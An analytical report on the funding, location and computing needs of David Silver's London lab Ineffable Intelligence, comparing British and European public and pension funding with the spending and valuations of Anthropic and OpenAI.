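London's new labs rely on DeepMind, a research centre that an American company owns and could shrink. DeepMind's top executive job moved to California in August, and the talks over Emulate became public six weeks later, though the timing doesn't show that one caused the other. Kahn reports that a series of departures has contributed to a perception that DeepMind is struggling. A weaker DeepMind might help London at first, because more researchers would leave to start companies. But today's founders spent years learning their trade in a large, well-funded lab. If DeepMind did less research in London, there would be fewer such people in ten years, and none of the new companies is large enough to replace DeepMind.

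Other American labs are expanding in the same neighbourhood. RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027* reports that OpenAI had around 200 people in London in April and that its new King's Cross office will hold 544. Quinn's *Anthropic Announces Major UK Expansion* reports that Anthropic also had about 200 and that its new office nearby has space for 800. If they fill these offices, the two companies could more than triple their combined London staff, from about 400 to 1,344.

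Only some of these people compete directly with Ineffable's researchers. Anthropic's London staff included 60 AI researchers, according to *All aboard Claude* (IT Channel Oxygen, 2026), and OpenAI's included 30 in February, according to *OpenAI to Establish Its Largest International Research Hub in London* (Bowden, 2026). The rest work in sales, policy, customer support and engineering. But OpenAI plans to make London its largest research hub outside the United States, and its teams there already help to develop future models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces first permanent London office in UK expansion push*. The two companies' 90 researchers still far outnumber the 12 people at Metis or the fewer than 30 at Recursive.

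OpenAI announced the London office a week after pausing its main British data centre project. It seems more interested in hiring researchers in Britain than in building data centres there. NDTV reported that an executive at British Land, which lets offices to technology companies, also gave talent as the main reason for the expansion.

Constantin (2026), in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*, writes that the boom is squeezing local start-ups. The squeeze probably has more to do with pay than with rent. Large technology companies have leased more than a million square feet in London since the start of 2025, about 7% of all lettings, according to figures from the estate agent Knight Frank cited by NDTV. That leaves plenty of offices for everyone else, except perhaps around King's Cross, where Metis also plans to be. Start-ups find it harder to avoid competing on salaries, because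 researchers can change labs without moving house. Ineffable has enough cash to compete for them, unlike a lab with $8 million.

The American offices could still help London by bringing in specialists from abroad who later leave to start companies, as Silver did when he left DeepMind. That would take years, and those founders could also go to San Francisco. Some European companies move to the US as they grow, as the software company Gravitee did in 2024. Recursive already had an office there when it announced its first round.

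### What would keep Ineffable in London

The UK government calls Ineffable "anchored in Britain" in its press release but does not explain what ties the company to the country. It could be the company's registration, its staff, Silver's own preference or terms attached to the public investment.

Ineffable's British registration is documented, but it ties the company only weakly to the country. It makes Ineffable subject to British company law but doesn't determine where anyone works. It also doesn't prevent a foreign company from becoming Ineffable's parent, which can happen without a sale. In a common arrangement called a flip, a British start-up's shareholders swap their shares for shares in a new American company, which then owns the start-up. American investors sometimes ask for this because they prefer American corporate law. Silver seems to hold enough shares that he could probably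 refuse, and there is no sign that anyone has asked him.

Staff would tie the company to London more strongly, because people with homes and children in a city are hard to move. In September, Kahn described the company as London-based. But Ineffable hasn't published how many people it employs or where, and its new cofounders' job titles don't include locations. The tie would also weaken if the company did most of its later hiring elsewhere.

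Silver's own preference probably matters most for now. He could presumably have started the company in California, but he chose London. He doesn't appear to have publicly promised to stay, however. The UK government's release quotes two ministers and two officials on the importance of building the company in Britain, but it doesn't quote Silver.

The public money has no documented conditions. The closest the release comes is saying that the two public investors will support Ineffable as it "grows its team and scales its operations from the UK". That is what the government hopes will happen, and the release mentions no penalty if the company does something else. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he was delighted that Silver was working "right here in the UK". That was true in April, but it isn't a commitment. Josephine Kant of the Sovereign AI Fund came closer to describing a policy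 when she said founders should never have to choose between their ambition and their home. The fund would achieve that by making Britain attractive enough that founders don't want to leave, which is harder to verify than compliance with a contract.

A binding condition to stay in London might not have been worth much. The public investors had little to bargain with, because Silver could easily have replaced their money. Ineffable could also have kept its headquarters in London while putting most of its researchers elsewhere. If the lab does move, it would probably hire senior researchers abroad and open a Californian office well before changing its registered address, so the government should watch for both as early warnings.

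## Whether European and public funds could lead such a round

The £500 million that the Sovereign AI Fund launched with would not have covered Ineffable's whole round. It is about $675 million at the rate used in Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026), or 61% of what Ineffable raised. But a lead investor doesn't have to fund a whole round. Two leads investing $300 million each would have supplied just over half of Ineffable's, so $300 million is a reasonable test of whether a European or public fund could have replaced Sequoia or Lightspeed as a lead.

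### How large a fund has to be

Venture funds spread their money because most start-ups disappoint and a few produce nearly all the profit. If a $1 billion fund loses a tenth of its money on one company, the remaining $900 million has to grow by 11% to repay the fund's investors, known as limited partners. If it loses half, the rest has to double. Limited partners therefore usually cap how much a fund can put into any one company, commonly at 10–20% of the total. The fund has to keep part of that allowance for later rounds, or it can't buy enough new shares to keep its stake from shrinking.

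| Cap on one company | Fund needed for a $300 million cheque | Fund needed if it keeps as much again for later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3 billion | $6 billion |
| 15% | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| 20% | $1.5 billion | $3 billion |

Few European venture funds are that big. Highland Europe, which backs growing technology companies, closed a €1.1 billion fund in July (Dina, 2026, *Highland Europe closes a €1.1bn fund to keep backing European scale-ups*). That is about $1.3 billion, more than Ineffable's whole round, but a $300 million cheque would have used nearly a quarter of it on a company with no product. The same cheque is less than 1% of the money Lightspeed manages. If Highland capped each investment at 10% of the fund, it could have paid about $130 million, enough to be a prominent investor in the round but probably not to lead it.

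European investors can get around the problem by sharing the lead, as three of them did at AMI, or by bringing in an industrial company like ASML, which invests its own money and has no limited partners to cap the amount. The EU has now also tried to build a much bigger fund.

### The Scaleup Europe Fund

EQT manages the EU's Scaleup Europe Fund, which co-led Mistral's September round. The fund has €5 billion, or about $5.8 billion, so it could invest $300 million using only about 5% of its money. In August, it co-led a €1 billion round for Iceye, a Finnish satellite company, a day after the European Commission announced that the fund would start investing, according to Law360's *Debevoise Guides EQT On €1B European Satellite Biz Funding*. *Europe's $6B Tech Fund Just Made Its First Big Investment* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reported that this was the fund's first investment.

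But the fund could not have led Ineffable's round, because it wasn't investing in April. It was still raising money in June, when Denmark's state investment fund, EIFO, committed €200 million (Didymus, 2026, *EIFO anchors EQT-managed European scaleup fund with €200m commitment*).

The fund also invests only from Series B onward, according to S&P Global (2026). Read literally, this rule excludes both Ineffable's seed round and its next round, which would normally be called a Series A, however large it is. It would also have excluded AMI's seed round. EQT may care more about a company's size than about the label on its round. But the rule presumably exists to limit the fund to companies with customers and some record of growth, and a frontier lab needs its billion dollars before it has either. The fund is therefore well suited to filling the late-stage gap that Prosus complains about, but not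 to funding labs like Silver's.

It is also unclear whether a British company could get the money. Pavel Ermoline of the investment platform Moonfare told S&P Global that the fund could help "more European companies" grow with less American capital, which may or may not include British ones. The precedent is discouraging, because when Britain rejoined Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, the agreement left out the part that buys shares in start-ups. EQT Ventures, which has already invested in Ineffable, is a better prospect for a London lab seeking EQT's money.

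### What the Sovereign AI Fund offers

Britain's own fund is a ninth of the size and works differently. It buys shares on market terms in companies from their earliest funding to growth, according to Sovereign AI's *Backing British AI Startups*, and advertises cheques of £1–10 million. (The website's description for search engines gives an upper limit of £20 million.) A £500 million fund could put £50–100 million into one company under the usual 10–20% cap, so the government has chosen to make many small investments. A larger fund that invested the same way still wouldn't lead a billion-dollar round.

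A £10 million investment makes up a much larger share of an ordinary round. It would have covered more than a quarter of Inherent's $50 million, and it is more than Stanhope raised in total. By late November the fund had bought shares in at least six companies.

| Company | Work | Announced in 2026 | Size of round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callosum | Software that lets different kinds of chip work together | April | Undisclosed |
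| Ineffable Intelligence | Reinforcement learning | April | $1.1 billion |
| Isomorphic Labs | Drug discovery | May | €4.6 billion, by Tech.eu's database |
| Potential Sciences | AI for chemistry and new medicines | November | Undisclosed |
| Fractile | AI chips | November | Over £500 million |
| Agon | Autonomous defence systems | November | $70 million |

Isomorphic is an odd choice for a fund with "sovereign" in its name, since Alphabet created the company. Fractile, based in London and Bristol, is easier to explain, because most of the world's AI runs on American-designed chips. But the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) names three other investors, all American: CapitalG (another Alphabet investment arm), Lightspeed and Redpoint.

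Before the Fractile announcement, Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in AI chip start-up Fractile* relayed a *Telegraph* report that the fund was investing hundreds of millions of pounds. The report is probably wrong, because even £200 million would be 20 times the fund's usual maximum and more than a third of all its money. The newspaper may have confused the fund's contribution with the round's total. The government hasn't published the amount, but if the report is right, the fund can lead very large rounds after all.

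The fund's normal cheques can make up a much larger share of a smaller round, such as Agon's. *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal* (Wraight, 2026) reports that Agon raised $70 million at a $450 million valuation, with the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, a separate state fund, also taking part. The public contribution is again undisclosed, but £10 million would have been about 19% of Agon's round and 3% of the company, compared with about 1% of Ineffable's round and 0.25% of that company.

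#### Computing time, contracts and first refusal

The fund also offers start-ups up to a million hours of AI chip time on the state's supercomputers, spread across as many chips as they need. Isambard-AI has about 5,400 chips, so a million hours would use the whole machine for just under eight days. At an illustrative £2 an hour, that time would be worth £2 million, which is substantial for a company that has raised £6 million but very little next to Ineffable's $1.1 billion. The government expected to give out computing time worth tens of millions of pounds in the first year, according to its *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. Six start-ups shared the first allocations, and about 30 more were in discussions. Sovereign AI hasn't published how much computing time Ineffable gets.

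Some of the first six gave the fund a right of first refusal in return. This normally lets the holder match another investor's offer and take some or all of that investor's place. The government presented the rights as a way of "ensuring the public captures value" from its computers. But they are worth having only if the fund can afford to use them. If one of these companies later raised £300 million and the right covered a tenth of the round, the fund would need £30 million, three times its usual maximum. Such rights can also put off other investors, who dislike spending weeks negotiating a deal and then losing part of it.

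The state can also be a customer. Global Government Forum reported in May that the government was considering £96 million of research contracts for AI start-ups, worth up to £5 million each. The contracts would pay for at least 19 projects by March 2030 and let the companies keep their intellectual property. The government has separately advertised £282 million of research and development support under the Sovereign AI name, but has not said whether it comes out of the £500 million. If it does, £218 million was left for buying shares, equal to about 27% of Ineffable's round.

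### The British Business Bank could afford it

The British Business Bank has far more money. In October 2025 the UK government (2025) raised the Bank's financial capacity by £10.3 billion to £25.6 billion, of which £8 billion is guarantees and the rest loans and shares. The British Business Bank expected this to increase its investments by two-thirds, to around £2.5 billion a year. A $300 million cheque is about £222 million, or 9% of that annual total, so the Bank could have led Ineffable's round if size were the only constraint.

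The Bank invested $20 million instead because its purpose is to help smaller businesses get finance, and £222 million for one research company would have left less money for many others. It works mostly through lenders and funds that other people run, but it also buys shares directly, and it made nine AI investments in the year to April, including in the self-driving company Wayve and PolyAI. Its five-year plan is to make more and larger investments of this kind so that strategically important companies can raise money at home, according to Business Matters' *British Business Bank sets out five-year plan to transform small business finance*.

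The same plan allows the Bank to write cheques of more than £100 million to venture funds. This may be a more realistic way to produce a British lead investor, because private managers would choose the companies and other investors would share the losses. But a fund that can put no more than 10% of its capital into one company would need about £2.2 billion to lead a round with $300 million, and a £100 million cheque from the Bank would be less than a twentieth of that.

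Between October and July, the Bank put more than £600 million into growing British companies, according to the government's reply to MPs in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Investing in the UK economy* (2026). It also secured the first £200 million for the British Growth Partnership, a fund through which pension savings can go into such companies. That £200 million would not cover one $300 million investment.

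### Pension savings

Any European fund of several billion dollars would need pension money, but British workplace pensions are a difficult source. Most savers never choose their investments, so their money goes into a default fund, and employers compare these funds largely on price. Investing with a venture firm that charges 2% a year and a fifth of the profits makes a default fund look expensive. Venture investments are also hard to sell, while savers expect to move their pensions at short notice.

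The government has relied on voluntary promises to overcome this. In 2023, eleven large pension providers signed the Mansion House Compact, which covers shares in unlisted companies. In 2025, a larger group signed the Mansion House Accord, which covers private markets in general.

| Source | Promise | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Mansion House Compact | 5% of default funds in unlisted companies by 2030 | £1.6 billion committed by October 2025 |
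| Mansion House Accord | 10% of default funds in private markets by 2030, half of it in the UK | 6.6% (£22.1 billion) at the end of 2025, including 3.3% (£11.1 billion) in the UK |
| British Growth Partnership | No published target | £200 million by July 2026 |
| ABP, the Dutch public-sector pension fund | About €1 billion for European venture capital over three years | €250 million committed to the Scaleup Europe Fund by October 2026 |

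Financial News' *Mansion House Accord signatories hold £22.1bn in private markets after first year* (2026) compares figures from the pension industry's own trade bodies with the Accord's 2030 targets, and the signatories seem to be about two-thirds of the way there. But private markets include infrastructure and property, as Actuarial Post's *Mansion House Accord signatories £11.1bn in Private Markets* makes clear, so a pension fund can meet its commitment by buying wind farms and student flats.

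The Compact is a better guide to funding for start-ups, and it has gone much less well. Holloway (2026) writes in *Mansion House Compact Falls Short as VC Scepticism Deepens* that progress has become very slow and that people in the industry openly doubt the 2030 target. In more than two years, these providers committed £1.6 billion (about $2.2 billion) to unlisted companies of every kind, which is roughly enough for two rounds the size of Ineffable's. Stapleton (2026) reports in *Mansion House Accord private capital allocations rise to 6.6% of DC assets* that private capital firms called the progress "disappointing" in October.

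Those firms would earn fees on the missing money. Michael Moore, who heads their trade body, warned that Britain could miss "a once-in-a-generation opportunity for sovereign UK leadership in tech" (quoted in *How boring can the Mansion House Accord get for pension savers?*, Tapper, 2026). Tapper, a pensions blogger, complains that the providers haven't explained to ordinary savers why private investments should give them a better pension. This seems more important, since the savers would bear the losses. The Pensions Regulator found that schemes were willing to invest in British private companies but faced practical and structural barriers. It also found that success would depend on a supply of suitable investments (*Pension schemes face practical barriers to investing in UK growth, finds TPR*, Professional Pensions, 2026).

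If the Accord signatories reached their 5% British target now, they would add about £5.7 billion. Their current £11.1 billion is 3.3% of roughly £336 billion, and 5% would be £16.8 billion. About two-fifths of the increase would pay for a £2.2 billion venture fund. Pension providers therefore have enough money for such a fund, but nobody has yet shown that they want to use it that way.

The EU figures are mostly commitments by individual institutions. In October, *ABP commits €250m to EQT-run Scaleup Europe Fund* (Didymus, 2026) reported ABP's €1 billion plan, which presumably includes the €250 million for the fund. ABP manages roughly €500 billion, so the plan is about 0.2% of its assets, while the 3% that Prosus recommends would be €15 billion. The fund also collects committed money over several years, as it finds companies to back.

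European investors are interested in AI. S&P Global reports that private equity and venture firms in the EU invested $6.8 billion in local AI companies in 2025, up 83%, and $6.2 billion in American ones. Both totals are probably too high, because S&P Global lists the American chipmaker Groq's $750 million round as the largest outbound investment, although the German firm involved was only one participant. Even so, many European firms evidently prefer to invest in American AI companies, and a larger pool of pension money wouldn't necessarily stay in Europe.

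### Policy under Andy Burnham

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July and abolished the science and technology department that had launched the Sovereign AI Fund. The fund survived and made three of its six known investments in November. The Cabinet Office now announces its investments, and Kanishka Narayan is still the AI minister. Burnham's pensions minister, Torsten Bell, has kept the voluntary targets but called for faster progress, warning that 2030 is "practically tomorrow" (Stapleton, 2026, *Pensions minister calls for 'acceleration of progress' on UK growth investment*).

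The October Budget gave the sovereign fund another £60 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), bringing it to £560 million, or about 69% of Ineffable's round at April's exchange rate. The chancellor, John Healey, told MPs that AI is the clearest case for state involvement, but the money went mainly to security. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, puts the whole package at more than £700 million, including £165 million for biosecurity and £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million in credits for their models to a new biosecurity laboratory, more than three times what the fund received. The Budget also doubled the British Business Bank's commitments to women-led businesses and funds to £200 million, as Young (2026) reported in *Healey doubles British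 Business Bank women-led backing to £200m*, but neither this nor the security measures would help Britain lead a billion-dollar round.

In September, British technology executives called for over £20 billion for sovereign AI infrastructure (Koopman, 2026, *'Resilience or reliance'*), which some of them would presumably like to build. Koopman's *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants* reports that just before the Budget they also warned that Britain could become dangerously dependent on foreign companies without a full strategy. The extra £60 million is 0.3% of what they asked for, though they mainly wanted data centres and computing power rather than shares in start-ups.

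### Do small public stakes achieve anything?

The two public investors together own less than 0.7% of Ineffable, so the view that their stakes are too small to matter is hard to dispute. Supporters of public stakes usually reply that they signal confidence and so attract other investors. That can work when the government knows something those investors don't. For example, a private investor can't easily judge whether the armed forces will want Agon's systems, and an investment by the state's national security fund is some evidence that they might. Sequoia didn't need such a signal to take an interest in Ineffable, since it was negotiating with David Silver before the Sovereign AI Fund existed.

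Computing time and follow-on rights are better arguments for small stakes, but again they apply mostly to small companies, and only weakly to Ineffable. A start-up that gets £2 million of computing time doesn't have to sell shares to pay for it, and if it does well, the fund may be able to invest in its next round.

Critics also doubt that civil servants can pick good companies. *British Business Bank triples profit as SME finance hits record £9.4bn* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the Bank's profit tripled to £426 million in its latest financial year, which at least shows that a state investor needn't lose money. But that figure covers all the Bank's activities in one year, and its recent AI investments are too young to judge. The Sovereign AI Fund has existed for less than eight months. A more convincing defence is that the Fund invests on market terms, often beside experienced private firms.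 In Ineffable's round, two of the world's best-known venture firms had examined the company and negotiated the price, and the Fund could rely on their work.

This defence makes it harder to answer the complaint that foreign money would have come anyway. If the fund invests only where Sequoia already wants to, it will avoid many bad companies but won't change which ones get funded. Backing companies that private investors have turned down could change that, but the fund would be relying on its own judgement. It can do some of each across its portfolio. With Ineffable it took the safer course, though investing in a company with no product is still risky.

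In return, the public got a share of any profit. If Ineffable became worth ten times its April valuation, the Bank's $20 million would be worth up to $200 million, depending on how much later share sales diluted its stake. That is a good reason for a state bank to invest, but it has little to do with sovereignty. The same money might have done more for a company that couldn't find another backer.

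Leading the round would have given the government a real say over the terms, perhaps including where Ineffable does its research. To invest £222 million while putting no more than 10–20% of its money into one company, the fund would have needed £1.1–2.2 billion, two to four times its present size. The government could afford that, since it spends over a trillion pounds a year. The founder would also have had to choose the government over Sequoia, and a minister would have had to be willing to explain the loss to Parliament if Silver's idea failed and the company never sold anything.

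## How a billion dollars compares with what leading labs spend

In February, Semafor wrote that Mistral, then valued at $14 billion, was worth barely 2% of OpenAI. Mistral's September round raised its valuation by roughly three-quarters, to more than €21 billion (about $24.4 billion). Mistral is still worth about 2% of OpenAI, because OpenAI's valuation rose about as fast.

OpenAI's latest reported valuation, $1.25 trillion, is provisional. It comes from the first $11 billion of a round that could reach $20 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). The round was still incomplete on 1 December, and OpenAI had cut its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion after investors showed less interest than it expected (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). The stock market now sets Anthropic's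 valuation, which was $1.5 trillion when the company priced its IPO on 18 November (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*) and close to $2.2 trillion by 3 December (ABC Bourse, 2026, *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%*).

| Lab | Latest valuation | Mistral as a share of it | Ineffable as a share of it | Cash from selling 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $2.2 trillion, December 2026 | 1.1% | 0.2% | $22 billion |
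| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion, target for an unfinished round | 2.0% | 0.4% | $12.5 billion |
| Mistral | $24.4 billion, September 2026 | 100% | 21% | $244 million |
| Ineffable | $5.1 billion, April 2026 | – | 100% | $51 million |

Whether Mistral has kept up depends on which American lab it is compared with. Anthropic was worth $380 billion in February, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. Mistral's value was then 3.7% of Anthropic's, more than three times the percentage it is now.

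These ratios compare what investors expect the companies' shares to earn, not how good their models are. For labs with customers, the ratios largely follow sales. OpenAI had $50 billion in annualized revenue at the end of September, according to a *Financial Times* report that Deutscher cites. If Mistral reaches its target of $1 billion for 2026, its sales will also be about 2% of OpenAI's. Ineffable has no sales, so its 0.4% reflects only a guess about what Silver might achieve.

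A company with a high valuation can raise the same amount by selling a smaller share of itself, as the last column of the table shows. Anthropic (2026) sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, and its underwriters exercised an option to buy 147 million more. The sales raised about $91.6 billion before fees, which is 83 times Ineffable's round and more than Atomico expects all European start-ups to raise this year. Anthropic sold roughly 6% of itself for that money, while Ineffable sold about 21.6% for $1.1 billion.

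Ineffable's two lead investors have also backed Anthropic. Lightspeed co-led Anthropic's $13 billion round in 2025, and Sequoia co-led its $65 billion round in May, a month after the Ineffable announcement. For both firms, Ineffable is partly a hedge against language models turning out to be the wrong approach.

### Ten days of Anthropic's computing

Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to figures Sacra collected from its stock market filing. That is about $107 million a day, so Ineffable's whole round would have covered just over ten days. Anthropic's spending is growing quickly. It spent less in the first six months of the year than in the following three, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

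About half of the third-quarter cost was for computers that Anthropic rented at short notice. Anthropic said this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). To avoid these prices, it has signed long-term deals. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts its total commitments at about $895.4 billion, mostly for computing. One contract commits Anthropic to paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, although either side can end it with 90 days' notice. That figure comes from SpaceX's prospectus by way of CNBC and the website youraireference.pages.dev (2026).

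OpenAI hasn't published comparable accounts, but its audited figures for 2025 reached the press. According to Cape Fear Advisors' summary in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had $34 billion in costs and paid close to half of that to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power.

| Spending | Amount | How long $1.1 billion would cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's computing, January–September 2026 | $18.8 billion | 16 days |
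| Anthropic's computing, July–September 2026 | $9.86 billion | 10 days |
| Anthropic's commitments due in the year from October 2026 | $69.8 billion | 6 days |
| Anthropic's SpaceX contract | $1.25 billion a month | 27 days |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft in 2025 | Almost $17 billion | 24 days |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Ineffable, because Anthropic uses much of its computing power to answer requests from paying customers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion. Ineffable has no customers and can use all the computing power it rents for research. If research made up a quarter of Anthropic's computing bill (an assumed share, for illustration), Ineffable's money would still equal only about 41 days of that spending, and Ineffable's research could take years.

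Chinese labs have shown that a good model can cost much less than one might expect from these totals. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that the final training run for its V3 language model took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which it priced at $2 each, or $5.6 million. Ineffable's round would pay for nearly 200 such runs. But DeepSeek's figure left out salaries, earlier research and failed experiments, which are most of what a lab like Ineffable has to pay for. The figure is also two years old, and Chinese models have since grown. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), about four times as many as V3.

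### What the round could buy

A chip-hour is one processor running for one hour, so a chip running all year uses 8,760 chip-hours. Neither Ineffable nor Google has published the price Ineffable pays per chip-hour, so the table starts from DeepSeek's $2 and adds two higher prices, since newer chips usually cost more to rent.

| Assumed price per chip-hour | Chip-hours for $1.1 billion | Chips running for one year | Chips running for two years on half the money |
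|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 550 million | 62,800 | 15,700 |
| $4 | 275 million | 31,400 | 7,800 |
| $8 | 138 million | 15,700 | 3,900 |

The last column is the most realistic, because Ineffable also has to pay its staff and will want the money to last. At $4 an hour, it could run about 7,800 chips for two years. That is more than the public supercomputer Isambard-AI has, but less than half of what Mistral's computing service was starting with. At the same price, Anthropic's third-quarter spending would have paid for about 1.1 million chips running throughout that quarter.

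Ineffable also has a harder choice than Anthropic about how to buy computing power. A long contract lowers the hourly price of chips, but it commits money before Silver knows which experiments will work and leaves him less room to change course than short contracts would.

### The Nvidia and Google agreements

In early May, a week after Ineffable announced its round, Nvidia announced that engineers from the two companies would work together on systems for reinforcement learning. In pretraining, a fixed collection of human data passes through the chips, and engineers know in advance what is coming. In reinforcement learning, the system produces its own data as it goes:

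1. Copies of the model act in simulated worlds.
2. The simulations work out what happens, and the system scores the results.
3. Other chips use the scores to update the model.
4. The updated model goes back to the copies, which start acting again.

A delay at any step can leave expensive chips idle at the others. The cycle repeats constantly, which puts heavy demands on memory and on the connections between chips. The engineers are trying to build a pipeline that keeps every step supplied. They were starting on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips and would then be among the first to try the successor, Vera Rubin. Silver's system may need new kinds of model, since it will learn from experiences very unlike human language.

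The second agreement, announced on 16 June, supplies the machines. Google Cloud and Ineffable Intelligence's *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission* (2026) says that Ineffable will run one of the largest clusters of A5X, Google's name for its Vera Rubin machines. It doesn't give the number of chips, the price, the length of the contract or the location of the data centre. Google is Ineffable's "preferred" cloud partner, which suggests that Ineffable can use others. Kahn credits Heather Gorham, formerly of Flying Fish, with helping to secure the deal.

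Silver said his company had evaluated the market and found Google the best fit for reinforcement learning. That may well be true, though Google was also his former employer and one of his investors.

### How the money returns to the investors

Nvidia and Google both bought shares in Ineffable, and both now earn money when it rents computing power. Suppose Ineffable spends half its round with Google Cloud, and Google spends 40% of what it receives on Nvidia's hardware. Both shares are invented, but they show how the money moves:

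- Ineffable pays Google $550 million.
- Google pays Nvidia $220 million of that.
- Nvidia gets back most of the $250 million that it invested, according to one unsourced report, and keeps its shares.

Nvidia still doesn't get its shares almost free, because it has to pay to make the chips and only part of the $220 million is profit. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, it could have sold these to another customer without investing anything. The investment brings Nvidia extra sales only if Ineffable would otherwise have bought fewer chips or bought them from a competitor.

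Critics worry that these arrangements make demand for chips look stronger than it is. A supplier that funds its customers also loses twice if they fail, because its shares in them become worthless and their orders stop. Ineffable is too small for this to matter much to Nvidia or Google, but similar arrangements elsewhere involve far larger sums. Google has invested in Anthropic and is one of its main suppliers, with about $121.3 billion of Anthropic's commitments going to Google's cloud, according to Rijo. Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft all took part in OpenAI's $122 billion round in March, and all three sell chips or computing power.

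Most of Ineffable's money came from investors that don't sell chips, so the funding is only partly circular. Much of it goes from venture firms' limited partners, through Ineffable in London, to suppliers in California, and so does the British state's money. If half the round is spent on Google Cloud, then in effect so is half of the British Business Bank's $20 million.

### Can a lab with two American suppliers be independent?

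Google and Ineffable said their agreement makes Ineffable "a cornerstone of Europe's growing AI ecosystem", but the company would depend on two American companies. One of them, Google, is also a competitor, because DeepMind can use Google's computers for similar research.

OpenAI and Anthropic also depend on outside suppliers, but those suppliers are mostly American, like the two labs, and answer to the same government. If Washington restricted the use of advanced chips abroad, a London lab could lose access while its Californian competitors kept theirs. A British founder, British registration and mostly British shareholders wouldn't prevent that.

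Google would be the easier of the two suppliers to replace. Other cloud companies also rent out Nvidia's chips, and Ineffable could move to one of them, though the move would take time and money. Leaving Nvidia would mean rewriting software for different hardware, and the joint engineering work will probably make that harder by fitting Ineffable's methods to Nvidia's designs.

Suppliers can also gain influence as shareholders. Anthropic limits this by giving some investors non-voting shares. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders as "primarily strategic business partners". Ineffable hasn't disclosed whether Google's and Nvidia's shares carry votes.

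### Does Silver's method need less money?

What the large labs spend may be a poor guide to what Silver needs if his approach is different enough, but Ineffable doesn't make this argument in its announcements with suppliers. According to its announcement with Google Cloud, learning from experience requires "enormous computational scale". Silver told Nvidia that discovering new knowledge requires "a very different approach", but a different approach can cost just as much.

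Still, $1.1 billion could plausibly go further at Ineffable than at the leading labs. The company doesn't have to serve customers, buy human data or release a new chatbot every few months to keep up with competitors. It could test its method in small simulated worlds and rent more chips only if the results improved as the worlds grew. Junhyuk Oh's work on using AI to discover learning algorithms might help too, since a better algorithm can get the same result from fewer attempts.

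The games that made Silver famous give mixed evidence about cost. AlphaZero needed no human games, but DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's chips to generate games of the system playing itself and fewer than 100 to train it on them. Most of the hardware therefore produced experience, which a language model gets largely from text that people have already written. Go also takes very little computing to simulate, because a computer can apply its rules almost instantly. Simulating a chemical reaction or a busy factory takes far more computing, and the simulation may be wrong in ways that the system learns to exploit.

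Starting without human data can also make the first success very hard to find. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with ten options, only one of them right. A system that chooses at random will finish the task about once in 100 billion billion attempts. If it has learned enough from people to choose correctly half the time at each step, it will finish about once in a million. At a hundredth of a cent per attempt, the first success would cost more than all the money in the world without that human data, and about $100 with it.

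This problem doesn't arise in Go, because the system plays a copy of itself. However badly both sides play, one of them wins, so there is always something to learn from. Researchers can imitate this in other fields by rewarding partial progress or starting with easy tasks, but they have to design the rewards and tasks for each new field. If Silver can find a general way to do this, a system without human data becomes much more affordable. Otherwise, his competitors have a large head start, because they already start reinforcement learning from language models.

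The large labs could also copy Silver if he succeeds. They would need time to understand the method, and Ineffable could keep the details secret, but they already have the chips. Ineffable's best chance is therefore to find something its competitors have overlooked or don't want to try, and get well ahead before they notice.

There is little public evidence so far on whether it can. The announcements with Nvidia and Google contain no experimental results, and Kahn's report on the September hires describes the recruits' earlier achievements, not the company's own work. Seven months is a short time for a new lab, and the Vera Rubin machines were only just becoming available when it chose them. But investors in the next round will probably want more evidence than Silver's record at DeepMind.

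### Forecasts of the next rounds

FutureSearch, a company that uses AI to make forecasts, gives a median forecast of $6.5 billion for the total Ineffable will have raised by the end of 2028, including the $1.1 billion. It gives a one in ten chance that the total will be below $1.15 billion, which would mean almost no new money, and the same chance that it will be above $28 billion.

The median forecast is based on a Series A of perhaps $3–4 billion, followed by another very large round or by borrowing against computing equipment. In the low forecast, the research programme stalls or funding collapses generally. In the high forecast, the company makes a breakthrough and has data centres that use a gigawatt of power, the capacity Mistral hopes to reach by 2030. These forecasts are guesses, because the company has no results to extrapolate from, and their very wide range is more informative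 than the median.

Even under the high forecast, Ineffable would still be behind the leading labs. Anthropic would spend $28 billion on computing in under nine months at its third-quarter rate, and $6.5 billion in about two months. If Ineffable raised no more money and made its $1.1 billion last until the end of 2028, it could spend about $34 million a month in total, roughly 1% of Anthropic's recent monthly spending on computing alone.

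How much of the company Silver would have to sell depends on when the results come. Reaching the median forecast would take another $5.4 billion. If Ineffable raised all of it by selling shares at April's $5.1 billion valuation, the new investors would own 51% of the company, and the stake held by Silver and the other pre-April shareholders would fall from about 78% to 38%. At a pre-money valuation of $20 billion, the new investors would get only 21%. Borrowing would avoid selling shares, but Ineffable has no revenue to repay a loan.
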